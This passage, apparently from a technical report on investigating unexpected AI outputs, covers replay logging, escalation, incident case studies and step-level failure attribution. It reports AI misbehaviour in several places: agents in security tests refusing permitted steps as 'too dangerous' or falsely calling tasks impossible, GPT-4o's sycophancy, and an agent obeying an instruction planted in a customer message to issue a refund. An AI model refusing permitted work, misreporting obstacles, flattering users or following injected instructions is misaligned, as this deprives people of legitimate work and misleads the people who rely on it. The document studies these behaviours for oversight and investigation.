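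Qin and colleagues also built a serving program, Vosti, with a computer-checked proof of determinism. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it is slower than the standard modes and runs on only one GPU. The proof covers a fixed combination of model, hardware and software, so it no longer applies if someone replays a case on a newer GPU.

A deterministic mode also has to be on when the unexpected result occurs. Switching it on afterwards makes the replays agree with one another, but not necessarily with the original run, whose rounding depended on other users' unrecorded requests. Investigators can partly get around this by giving the model the recorded text up to a chosen token and computing the probabilities for the next one, which keeps small differences from building up. *DiFR* (2025) describes a related check that compares a provider's tokens with those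 predicted by a trusted copy of the model using the same random seed, the number that starts a random number generator. The check could reliably detect within 300 tokens that a provider had rounded the model's weights to 4 bits to save money.

For most companies, deterministic serving is probably worthwhile in tests and in a few high-stakes tasks that they can identify in advance. For other tasks, they can save the full text and repeat a suspicious step many times.

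### Mahale's specification

An agent's run also depends on random choices, tools and the outside world. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) specifies what a company must record so that someone can later change one step of a run and hold everything else fixed. Its four levels are cumulative and unrelated to those in IEEE 7001.

L0 is general documentation plus logs in whatever detail the company chooses. At L1 an investigator can reconstruct the steps in order, which Mahale thinks most monitoring tools already allow. At L2 the investigator can replay the run with one step changed, and L3 adds what a finding needs to withstand a hostile reading. Requirements R1 to R12 build up these levels.

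| Level | Requirement | What to record | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | R1 | An identifier for the run, the number of each step, and the step whose output it used | Low |
| L1 | R2 | The type of each step, such as a model call, tool call or retrieval | Low |
| L1 | R3 | Every input and output, or a hash with the content kept elsewhere | Grows with use |
| L1 | R4 | A fixed rule that defines the outcome without using a model | Low |
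| L2 | R5 | The key that produced each random choice | None if designed in; impossible to add later |
| L2 | R6 | The probabilities from which the model's tokens were drawn | Highest |
| L2 | R7 | The exact model, serving software and hardware | Low |
| L2 | R8 | Whether each tool is safe to run again | Low |
| L2 | R9 | The outside information each tool read, and when | Grows with use |
| L3 | R10 | The run's records, for as long as the technical documentation | A matter of policy |
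| L3 | R11 | Who holds each part of a run that involves several companies | Needs agreement between companies |
| L3 | R12 | The direction of each measured effect, and how often a derived figure was undefined | Low |

Suppose an investigator wants to know how often an agent writes the wrong dose to a database. A rule that compares the recorded dose with the correct one always gives the same verdict on the same record. If a second model judges each run instead, its verdicts can also vary, so the investigator can't easily tell whether a change in the error rate comes from the agent or the judge.

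**Random choices (R5).** Suppose a model gives "3,000" a probability of 70% and "4,000" a probability of 30%. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "3,000" if it is below 0.7. Ordinary generators produce these numbers in sequence. If an altered replay includes one extra model call, every later step gets a different number, and the result may change for that reason alone.

Mahale computes the random number from a key containing only the run's identifier, the step number and the repetition number. Step 12 then gets the same random number whatever happened in the steps before it. An investigator who wants a fresh draw changes the repetition number. Mahale shows that without such a key, a step with no influence on the outcome can look exactly as important as the decisive one. R5 is the requirement to adopt first, because nobody can add the key to a run that has already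 finished without it.

**Probabilities (R6).** Reusing a random number does not guarantee the same token when the prompt changes, because the new prompt shifts the probabilities and therefore the range of random numbers that selects each token. Another method uses the probabilities from both runs to keep the same token as often as possible. Mahale compared the two methods on artificial data with 32 possible tokens. In a case where the probabilities overlapped by 82%, the second method kept the same token 82% of the time, while reusing the random number did so 41% of the time. With 100,000 possible tokens, which is closer to a real model, reusing the random number kept the same token as little as 0.4% of the time in one test at about the same overlap.

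Storing the probability of every possible token at each step of an answer takes a lot of space. With 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes per probability, a 1,000-token answer would need about 200 megabytes. A company with the model's weights and the saved context window can usually recompute the probabilities instead. A company that rents a model may be unable to store or recompute them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked the models available through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Only 23% of the working connections returned any probabilities, and those covered at most the 20 most likely tokens.

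**Software and hardware (R7).** This record should list the model version, the numerical precision of its weights, the versions of the serving software, the type of chip, and whether the calculations are batch-invariant. It takes a few lines per run. Without it, an investigator whose replay diverges from the original run can't tell whether the agent is inconsistent or the servers have changed.

**Tools (R8).** Mahale sorts tools into four classes. A pure tool, such as a calculator, changes nothing and always gives the same result for the same input. Running an idempotent tool twice has the same effect as running it once, as when an agent sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. Some tools have reversible effects, such as adding a calendar entry. The rest are unsafe to repeat, such as sending a payment. A single database connection can read, add and delete records, so it makes sense to label each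 operation separately.

**Outside information (R9).** The log should keep the content a tool read, such as the text of a web page, as well as the page's address. If the page has changed since the run, a replay that fetches it again will give the system different input. Nobody can add this record later either, unless someone archived the original version.

Mahale derived these requirements from the mathematics of attributing results to steps and has not tested them on a live deployment. No company has tried to meet them, and the cost estimates come from reasoning, not measurement. The case for R5, R7 and R8 is still strong because they cost so little. R6 is the first to drop, and Mahale expects companies to resist it. Attribution estimates are still possible without R6, but they are less precise.

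### Proving which version answered

A company that rents its model can meet R7 only by recording the version name the provider reports. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model version attestation, which would give the company proof of the version instead.

They compare the problem with examining a computer's disk, where the investigator keeps a stable copy to return to. In their invented case, a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. A regulator saves the transcripts and the reported version names, then learns that the provider has updated the model. The transcripts still show what the assistant wrote, but the regulator can no longer measure how often the old model would have done this or test whether a different prompt would have prevented it. The regulator can experiment on the new model, but must assume that it behaves like the old one. If the provider has retired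 the old model without a successor, even that is impossible.

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) tested how stable version names are by tracking a code that OpenAI attached to its answers to identify the configuration that produced them. They sent the same prompt to six model names 69,600 times over two months. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, even when it included a date meant to fix the version. OpenAI now marks the code as deprecated and omits it from its newer interface.

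A new code does not necessarily mean a new model, since OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers. It could reflect a different server, for instance. Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes in behaviour instead. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 model connections at ten providers and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the answer. They found 37 suspected changes, none on OpenAI's 19 connections. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two others did not reply.

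The two studies covered different months, and Chauvin and colleagues counted only large shifts, but together the studies suggest that many of OpenAI's configuration changes had little effect on the output. Hourly monitoring costs about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, so a company that depends on a rented model has little reason to skip it. The method shows that something changed and roughly when, but can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

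According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), nothing in an ordinary exchange with a provider proves that the advertised model replied. The paper cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that did not statistically match the original model's. *API-TAIL* (2026) examines providers that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. In 13 of 16 test settings, an audit of 200 requests had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that did this with one request in ten. The audit could not identify which answers came from the cheaper model, because the substitution can't be detected from a single response.

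Proving which model and settings produced a single answer requires the provider's help. Ristea and Mavroudis describe running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. When the model starts, the hardware records a hash of its weights and settings, and the system signs every answer with a key tied to that record. An outsider can check the signature without seeing the weights. But serving large models this way would take considerable engineering, and the method fails if the provider controls the whole checking system.

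Attestation would not keep an old model available either. A signed answer could prove that a retired version gave the wrong dose, even if nobody could run that version again. Companies that rent models for high-stakes work should also ask how long the provider will keep old versions and whether an investigator could use them.

### A replay with a search and a database write

Suppose a clinic asks an agent to update a painkiller's maximum daily dose in its database. The agent searches the web, writes 4,000 mg instead of the correct 3,000 mg, and tells the pharmacist that the update is complete. An investigator could treat the five steps of the run as follows.

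| Step | Unchanged replay | Altered replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model writes a search query | Run the model again | Run the model again |
| 2. The search tool returns web pages | Supply the saved pages | Supply the saved pages if the query is the same; otherwise search again and mark the results as new |
| 3. The model proposes a database command | Run the model again | Run the model again |
| 4. The database stores the dose | Supply the saved confirmation | Use an isolated copy of the database; refuse if there is none |
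| 5. The model writes its final answer | Run the model again, but send nothing | Run the model again, but send nothing |

The investigator should begin with unchanged replays, using the original random numbers. Suppose the agent proposes 4,000 mg in 97 out of 100 replays. The other three differ because of the servers, so under Mahale's rule the investigator would not report any effect that small. The investigator then removes an outdated page from the saved search results and repeats the test. If the agent now proposes 4,000 mg in only five replays, the page clearly mattered. If it still does so in 96, the figure probably came from somewhere else, perhaps another page or the model's training. To estimate how often the agent would make this mistake in general, the investigator would need to run it with fresh random numbers.

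In an altered replay, the model may write a search query for which there are no saved pages. Running a new search is harmless, but the results come from today's web, where someone may already have corrected the outdated page. The investigator can use these results to explore ideas, but they are not evidence of what the agent would have found at the time.

The database write needs the most care. Repeating the original command on the live database could overwrite the dose that the pharmacist has since corrected. Running it on a copy restored to the database's state just before the write avoids this, provided that the copy is disconnected from all other systems. If the clinic's real database automatically sends new doses to its infusion pumps, a connected copy might do the same.

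If there is no safe copy, the replay software should refuse to run the command and log the refusal. It should not return a fake success message, because step 5 would then depend on something that never happened. The investigator also has to report how many replays ended in a refusal. If 40 out of 100 stop because the agent tried to change the dose, the agent left the dose alone in the 60 that finish, and counting only those would make it look much safer than it is.

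## Getting a case from the user to the expert

Escalation means passing a case from a user or an automatic alert to someone who can investigate it. The investigator can replay the run only if its records still exist when the case arrives. Someone has to find the right trace, check that the problem is real, stop the system from deleting the records, and hand the case to a person with the right access.

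### Reports, alerts and run identifiers

Automatic alerts work well for faults that cause error messages or delays. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor at Microsoft that raises an alert when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour, and attaches a count of the error messages. In the paper's example, engineers could see at once from the messages that the cause was an application's expired secret keys.

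When an AI system gives a fluent answer with the wrong painkiller dose, no error message appears, so users often have to report the mistake themselves. In a study by Chen and colleagues, people reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents at Microsoft's other cloud services. The gap may narrow over time, because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. The AI services also had more false alarms (11.0% compared with 3.8%).

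Reports from people took longer to reach the right team than alerts from monitors. The alerts went to the correct team first time in 90.7% of cases, partly because each alert's title names the failing service, while engineers had to reassign 14.3% of the incidents that people reported. Generative AI incidents took about 70% longer to bring under control than others, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to these human reports.

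A good report button can provide much of the information that an alert does. When a user presses it, the software should attach the run's identifier, the time and the model version, because users rarely know them. Ezell and colleagues note that people who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which the company uses to find the logs. The user then only has to describe what they expected, what they got and what they did with the answer. The form should also ask for permission to read the conversation.

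The identifier has to be the same in every component's log. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, described systems that run in several clouds and write logs in different formats in a 2026 talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*. Only a trace ID connects the logs. With it, an engineer can see that a request bounced between three servers and returned too late, even though the error appeared somewhere else.

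### The first check and the hold

Whoever checks the case first needs to decide whether the problem is real, how serious it is, whether others have reported it, and who should take it. They don't need machine learning expertise, but they do need some caution about reruns, because a fault that appears in one run out of ten will not appear in three reruns 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Sidhu and colleagues recommend merging duplicate alerts and ranking the rest, so that reviewers don't get too many to read carefully. They add that no rule should hide alerts that are of a new type or in a high-severity category. Merged alerts should also keep all their run identifiers, since the investigator may find the cause by looking for what the affected runs have in common.

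The system may delete the trace while a report waits for review. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. They suggest that developers keep complete logs for a standard period and extend it when a case needs investigation. If the system keeps logs for 30 days, and a patient's complaint on day 20 waits 12 days in a queue, the trace will be gone two days before anyone opens the case. It would be safer for the software to place a short hold on the trace as soon as a report arrives. The person doing the first check can then extend or release the hold.

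The hold should cover the trace, the other records described earlier, and some normal runs from the same period for comparison. Some approved business customers have agreements under which OpenAI or Anthropic stores none of their data by default. In those cases, the provider has no data to preserve, and the customer's own log may be the only record.

### The handover

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template for reporting incidents to an outside body, and much of it also suits a handover inside a company. It asks for a description of what the system did, without causal explanations, and has a separate field for suspected causes. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and can add follow-up reports under the same incident number. (Reports that the law requires are a separate matter, covered later.)

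The table applies this approach to an invented case in which the healthcare assistant gave the wrong dose. It adds rows on reruns, repairs and held records to the template.

| Item | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Gave 4,000 mg as the maximum daily dose, with no source | Known |
| What the user expected | 3,000 mg, as in the current leaflet | Known |
| When it happened, and when someone noticed | 3 March at 14:10; complaint on 5 March | Known |
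| Run identifier, model version and settings | Attached automatically | Known, except that only the provider can confirm the version |
| Other people affected | About 40, from a search of the logs | Estimated |
| Harm | Whether anyone took the higher dose | Unknown |
| Reruns so far | Three, all with the correct dose | Known |
| Repairs so far | Staff replaced the leaflet on 5 March and kept the old copy | Known |
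| Records on hold, and records missing | Trace and old leaflet held; search tool's log not saved | Known |
| Suspected cause | The old leaflet | Unconfirmed |

The row on repairs is easy to forget. An investigator who doesn't know that staff replaced the leaflet may rerun the question, get the right dose and conclude that the first answer was a fluke. The handover should also go to someone who is allowed to read the conversation and can access the relevant systems. If the suspected cause is in the scaffold, that person may be one of the company's engineers. If it is in a rented model, the company will need a contact at the provider, who will need the provider's request identifier.

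An investigator still needs the trace after the company has given the user an explanation. "The assistant relied on an out-of-date leaflet" is a reasonable thing to tell a patient, but at least three different faults could have caused that error. The clinic may never have updated the leaflet, the search tool may have returned an old copy when a new one existed, or the model may have received both and used the wrong one. Each fault needs a different repair, and the investigator can't tell them apart without the trace. Asking the assistant why it gave that answer doesn't settle the question, because its reply is another output that has to be checked.

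### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

OpenAI launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update despite a warning. The company checks new versions with automatic evaluations and with what it informally calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff try them out. It also runs A/B tests, in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the evaluations generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No launch evaluation measured sycophancy, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

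The numbers were also weaker evidence than they looked. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of ratings as a measure of success. A model that had learned to please people would therefore tend to do well in the test, whether or not its answers had improved. The testers' impressions did not come from user ratings, which is a good reason to have given them more weight.

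OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Engineers changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the case.

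The company then said that behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, could block a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, planned an optional early trial for users, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

These changes give testers' impressions more weight, but OpenAI does not say how much unease is enough to stop a launch. Testers could make the decision easier by saving the conversations that bothered them. Someone could then run the same prompts through the old and new versions and ask people who don't know which is which to count the flattering answers.

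### Three bugs in Claude

In August and September 2025, Anthropic received many reports from users but could not connect them to a cause. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes three overlapping faults in the software and servers that ran its models.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for a much longer context window | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
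| Wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A software update exposed a compiler bug | 25 or 26 August (the account gives both) | Software sometimes left out the most probable token | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of those requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

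Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect the increase with a routine change made that day. Anthropic had a fix for the first fault 30 days after the fault began, and finished deploying it on its own platform and Google Cloud on 16 September. Deployment on Amazon's service was still under way when Anthropic published its account.

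Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. To illustrate how noise can hide such a fault, suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the average score falls by 0.16 percentage points. If 16% do, it falls by 3.2 points. Chance alone typically moves the score on a 500-question test by about 1.8 points in either direction, so a single test could easily miss the larger drop and would almost certainly miss the smaller one.

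The compiler bug was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The bug's behaviour also changed depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the update there as a precaution.

Privacy controls added to the difficulty by limiting how and when Anthropic's engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protected users but kept engineers from examining the faulty conversations they needed to see. A company can ease this conflict by letting engineers sort complaints by server, hardware and model version without opening the text. Sorting might have exposed the routing fault, because the affected requests shared a type of server. It would have helped less with stray Thai characters, but software can search for those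 without a person reading the conversation.

Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, and replaced the faulty calculation with a slightly slower exact one. It also said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve real users, and promised tools for investigating users' feedback without weakening their privacy.

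Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another wave of complaints to three product changes, made on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026. Again, the company could not at first tell the complaints from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. One change contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from a session. Engineers took more than a week to find it, partly because an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most of their sessions. Anthropic credited users who had sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples, and said more of its staff would use the exact version customers have.

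Fortune (2026) reported that users had complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses. Some had cancelled their subscriptions. A company that does not yet know the cause can at least confirm that it received a report and is investigating, and tell the user when the case is closed.

### Cases that nobody reports

Users never report many unexpected results. A patient who is told the wrong dose may believe it, and an agent may work overnight with no user watching. A company has to search its logs to find these cases.

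*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this. The guide comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and six other organisations. Its running example is a set of security tests in which AI agents try to find hidden text by breaking into practice systems. The agents had scored lower than expected, and the researchers wanted to know whether the tests had worked properly.

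First, the researchers wrote down what they wanted to find out and collected details of the set-up, such as the agents' tools, instructions and token limits.

**2. Preparing the logs**

They removed empty and incomplete runs and put the rest into one database with consistent fields. The database held 1,247 transcripts from four models attempting 15 challenges.

The third step is to read some of the transcripts. Dubois and colleagues warn that people are tempted to skip it. They recommend reading transcripts of different lengths, from both successes and failures, including any success that came suspiciously fast. In the low-scoring transcripts, some agents had declined to take key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway.

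The researchers then searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but a manual review showed that it missed clear refusals phrased in other ways, and that the wording varied between generations of models. The guide does not give the number of refusals missed.

**4. The researchers narrowed the question** from "Did the tests work?" to "Did the agents fail because they refused?" They listed the signs of refusal to look for, including indirect ones such as switching to an unrelated activity.

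**5. Build a scanner.** A scanner is any automatic method of finding a pattern in logs. This one was a language model instructed to sort each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal, or persistent refusal without any attempt at the task. It had to read whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. Early versions sometimes continued the security task instead of grading the transcript, so the researchers made the instructions clearer. The guide also recommends having the scanner explain its classification and cite the relevant passage, which makes false claims easier to catch.

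**6. Validate it.** The researchers compared the scanner's labels with a person's.

The researchers used the results to count refusals for each model. They could also have rerun the affected tasks or tested whether some tasks led to more refusals than others.

A company could use the same steps to look for wrong doses. Its scanner might flag every answer that contains a dose that isn't in the retrieved leaflet. The investigation of Claude's break-ins in 2026, described later, also used transcript reviews.

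### Validating a scanner

To validate a scanner, people label a sample of transcripts, ideally without seeing the scanner's labels, and then compare the two sets. The sample should include every category, unclear cases, and transcripts the scanner did not flag, so that people can find what it misses. One careful person may be enough for a fairly objective question, such as whether an agent refused. For a judgement, such as whether an answer is harmful, Dubois and colleagues advise using several people and measuring how often they agree.

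The two most important measures of a scanner are precision, the share of its flags that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that it flags. The F1 score combines them into a number between 0 and 1 that is high only when both are high. On 400 samples, the refusal scanner achieved an F1 of 0.998 for detecting whether an agent had refused, and it chose the correct one of the four categories 99.0% of the time.

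These results are excellent, but there are reasons for caution. The guide identifies the scanner as GPT-5 but gives scores for Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model achieved them. A single researcher supplied the labels. After reviewing the errors, the researchers widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that gave up and claimed the task was impossible, then tested the scanner on the same validation set again. Scores tend to be too high on examples that were used to improve a scanner, so it is better to set aside some labelled transcripts for a final test.

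A good score can also mislead when the problem is rare. Let p be the share of conversations with the problem, s the share of those that the scanner flags, and f the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. Then

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

A hypothetical company has 100,000 conversations, 100 of which contain a dangerous dose. Its scanner flags 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That produces 95 correct flags and 999 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in eleven is correct. Reviewing every flag at five minutes each would take one person about 91 hours.

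Yet the same scanner would score very well on a validation sample of 200 dangerous and 200 harmless conversations. It would flag 190 of the dangerous ones and two of the harmless ones, for a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97. The scanner works equally well in both settings, but dangerous conversations make up a far larger share of the sample than of the company's logs. A company should deliberately include rare cases in its sample, but it then has to recalculate the precision for the share found in real use.

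A second, more careful check can reduce the workload. If it keeps 95% of the real cases and 10% of the false alarms, reviewers will have about 190 conversations left, nearly half of them dangerous. However, the second check will miss another five real cases.

Missed cases are harder to count. The first scan in this example missed five dangerous conversations among the 98,906 it did not flag. Someone who read 1,000 of the unflagged conversations at random would probably find none of the five, but that result would still be consistent with as many as 300 missed cases. Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner first and labelling what it finds, or adding artificial examples of the problem.

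### Language models as first-line investigators

A language model can also do some of the first check, and Palcuie has found Claude extremely good at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve 2025, one of Anthropic's models began returning server errors. Claude searched the logs and found a fault in the code that processes images. It then found that around 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images and were part of a group of about 4,000 accounts created in the same period, and concluded that this was fraud. Without Claude, Palcuie would have filed the errors as an ordinary bug and not called the team that handles account abuse.

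Claude did much worse when it had to decide what had caused an outage. Anthropic's servers store intermediate results for text they have already processed. If they lose this cache, they have to process many prompts again, so the number of requests on the graph roughly doubles just as errors appear. Claude repeatedly mistook the extra requests for the cause and recommended adding servers, when engineers needed to repair the cache. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A written note about the cache solved that case, but Claude kept mistaking correlation for cause in others. Palcuie warned that new employees would readily believe its diagnosis.

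Tests on cloud computing faults support the same conclusion. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) had 11 language models diagnose 754 recorded faults in two online services. The best accuracy was 78% for one service and 68% for the other. GPT-5 named the correct cause without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it in 33.1% and 29.4% of cases, respectively. An engineer who received such a diagnosis would have no good way to tell it from a lucky guess.

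Models do worse still when they have only a written incident report. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a model identified that file uploads were failing but wrongly gave the cause as a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". The cause was a changed setting in the system that distributes traffic. The answer still scored well on automatic measures of text similarity because it described the symptom in the same words as the correct answer. This is another reason to attach the trace to every handover.

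These studies concern failing servers, which usually have a clear fault. Unexpected answers from a model may be harder to diagnose. The models are also improving quickly. Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the code change behind the reasoning bug, along with the surrounding code, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

For now, a model's diagnosis needs testing, just as a logged reason does. The diagnosis should list several possible causes, the log entries for and against each, and a replay that could distinguish between the causes. Similarly, when Claude drafts a postmortem for Palcuie's team, it marks every point it is unsure of, and the document stays unofficial until a person has resolved each one.

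## Finding the step that caused the result

An error often becomes visible at a later step than the one where it began. An ordinary program usually stops with an error message at the point of failure, but an agent may continue without any sign of trouble, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. An early bad decision may have no visible consequences until many steps later.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The money leaves at the third step, but that step only carries out the decision made at the second. An engineer who adds a check to the refund tool might stop the next bad refund, but the agent would still obey instructions planted in customers'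 messages.

### Who&When and its successors

Experts need about half an hour to examine a trace of 33 steps, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, some teams designed by hand and others assembled by software. For each run, experts labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step at which a correct action would have made the run succeed. They judged this from the logs, without running the corrected version.

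The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Mahale notes that the headline accuracy is an average over four test settings, so it doesn't show the differences between them.

Later methods do better, and *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the best results on Who&When among the 2026 methods compared here. Its method runs the trace through an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and collects the model's internal numbers for each step. A small second network then ranks the steps by how likely each is to be the cause. For the Who&When test, the researchers trained this network on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs from a separate collection. Because the internal numbers come from the model that reads the trace, an investigator does not need the weights of the agent that failed.

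The table gives the share of runs in which each method's first choice was the labelled step. "All at once" means a model reads the whole trace before answering, and "step by step" means it examines the steps in turn.

| Method | Who&When, groups assembled by software | Who&When, groups designed by hand | Who&When Pro, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all at once | 27.4% | 18.4% | 33.3% |
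| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 91.4% |

On the groups that people designed, even the best method is wrong two times in three. The far higher score in the last column comes from a different kind of test, *Who&When Pro*. It contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but these failures are probably tidier than ones that develop by themselves. Random guessing also succeeds a quarter of the time, so many runs must have only a few steps to choose from. Jin and colleagues trained their network on other runs from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned what an inserted error looks like.

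A ranked list can be useful even when the first choice is wrong. On one set of runs from TraceElephant, another benchmark, ReCast ranked the labelled step first in 36% of cases and in the top five in 78%. An investigator who can replay the run could test all five.

### Disagreement among experts

Low scores may be partly due to the labels. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three specialists, each with at least five years' experience in AI, reviewed 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1% were marked by only one specialist. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to search the web first would blame a different step from one who accepted starting with code.

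In and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with a single correct answer make language models look worse than they are. They instead compared each model's ranking of the steps with the specialists' combined ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On the groups designed by hand, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. Asking three different models once each worked better than asking one model three times, and the best combination of three different models scored 0.50.

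This criticism of Who&When is fair, and the advice to combine models is easy to follow. But matching the specialists' opinions doesn't show that a model found the right step, since three people who read the same misleading trace could all blame the wrong one.

### Changing one step and running the rest again

Attribution by intervention uses altered replays to find the responsible step. The investigator changes one thing partway through the run, lets the agent continue from there, and compares the outcomes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames a failure on the agent's history should have this kind of evidence. Someone who only reads a finished trace cannot tell whether a step caused the failure or just occurred in the same run.

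With Shah's open-source tool, an investigator can let the model choose again at one step, force it to take a particular action, replace the result of a tool call, edit the conversation up to that point, or switch to another model from then on. The method is based on the first of these, called resampling, in which the model gets exactly the same text as before and chooses again many times. If the support agent usually refuses the refund when it makes its decision again, that decision mattered to the result.

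*CausalFlow* (2026) instead tests a step by having a language model suggest several corrected versions of it. The step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. This shows whether a better action could have made the run succeed, while resampling shows how the outcome depends on the choices the agent normally makes. The tests can disagree because a correction may lead to success at a step where the agent would almost never have acted differently.

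The largest test of rerunning on real work here comes from Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They studied coding agents that repair faults in real software, where automatic tests decide whether a repair works. For each failed run, they restarted the agent from various points and counted how often it now succeeded. Let V(t) be the probability of success when the agent continues from the end of step t. The loss at step t is then

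V(t − 1) − V(t)

and the decisive step is the one with the largest loss. In one run, an agent was looking for the source of a fault in a plotting library. Before step 6, it succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts. At step 6 it ran a file search that led it to the wrong part of the program, and after that it succeeded in none of 32. The command itself was harmless, and a reader could easily skip over it.

This was typical of the main agent's 47 failed runs. The decisive step usually came about a quarter of the way through, often before the agent had changed any code, and 81% of the decisive steps only read something.

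Shen and colleagues also asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, to name the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. At two-thirds of the steps they named, the agent's chance of success did not fall. The two newest models also reported a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded. A human annotator flagged at most one of those ten, but the chance of success also did not fall at half of the tested steps from that person's labels.

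The choice of step made a practical difference. In estimates from the measured runs, restarting the agent at the point the measurements suggested raised its success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting it at a model's chosen step lowered the rate by 3 to 8 percentage points. When the researchers then restarted the agent 240 times at the suggested points, it succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued without a restart.

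The method requires an average of 331 partial reruns for each failure. Many failures also have no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, no step accounted for even half of the loss, because the agent's chances declined gradually. In simulations based on the measured runs, the full procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time. Shen and colleagues have more confidence in the point of no return, the step after which the agent's chance of success stays below 15% according to a statistical test. An investigator who finds a gradual decline should report the stretch of the run where it occurred rather than a single step.

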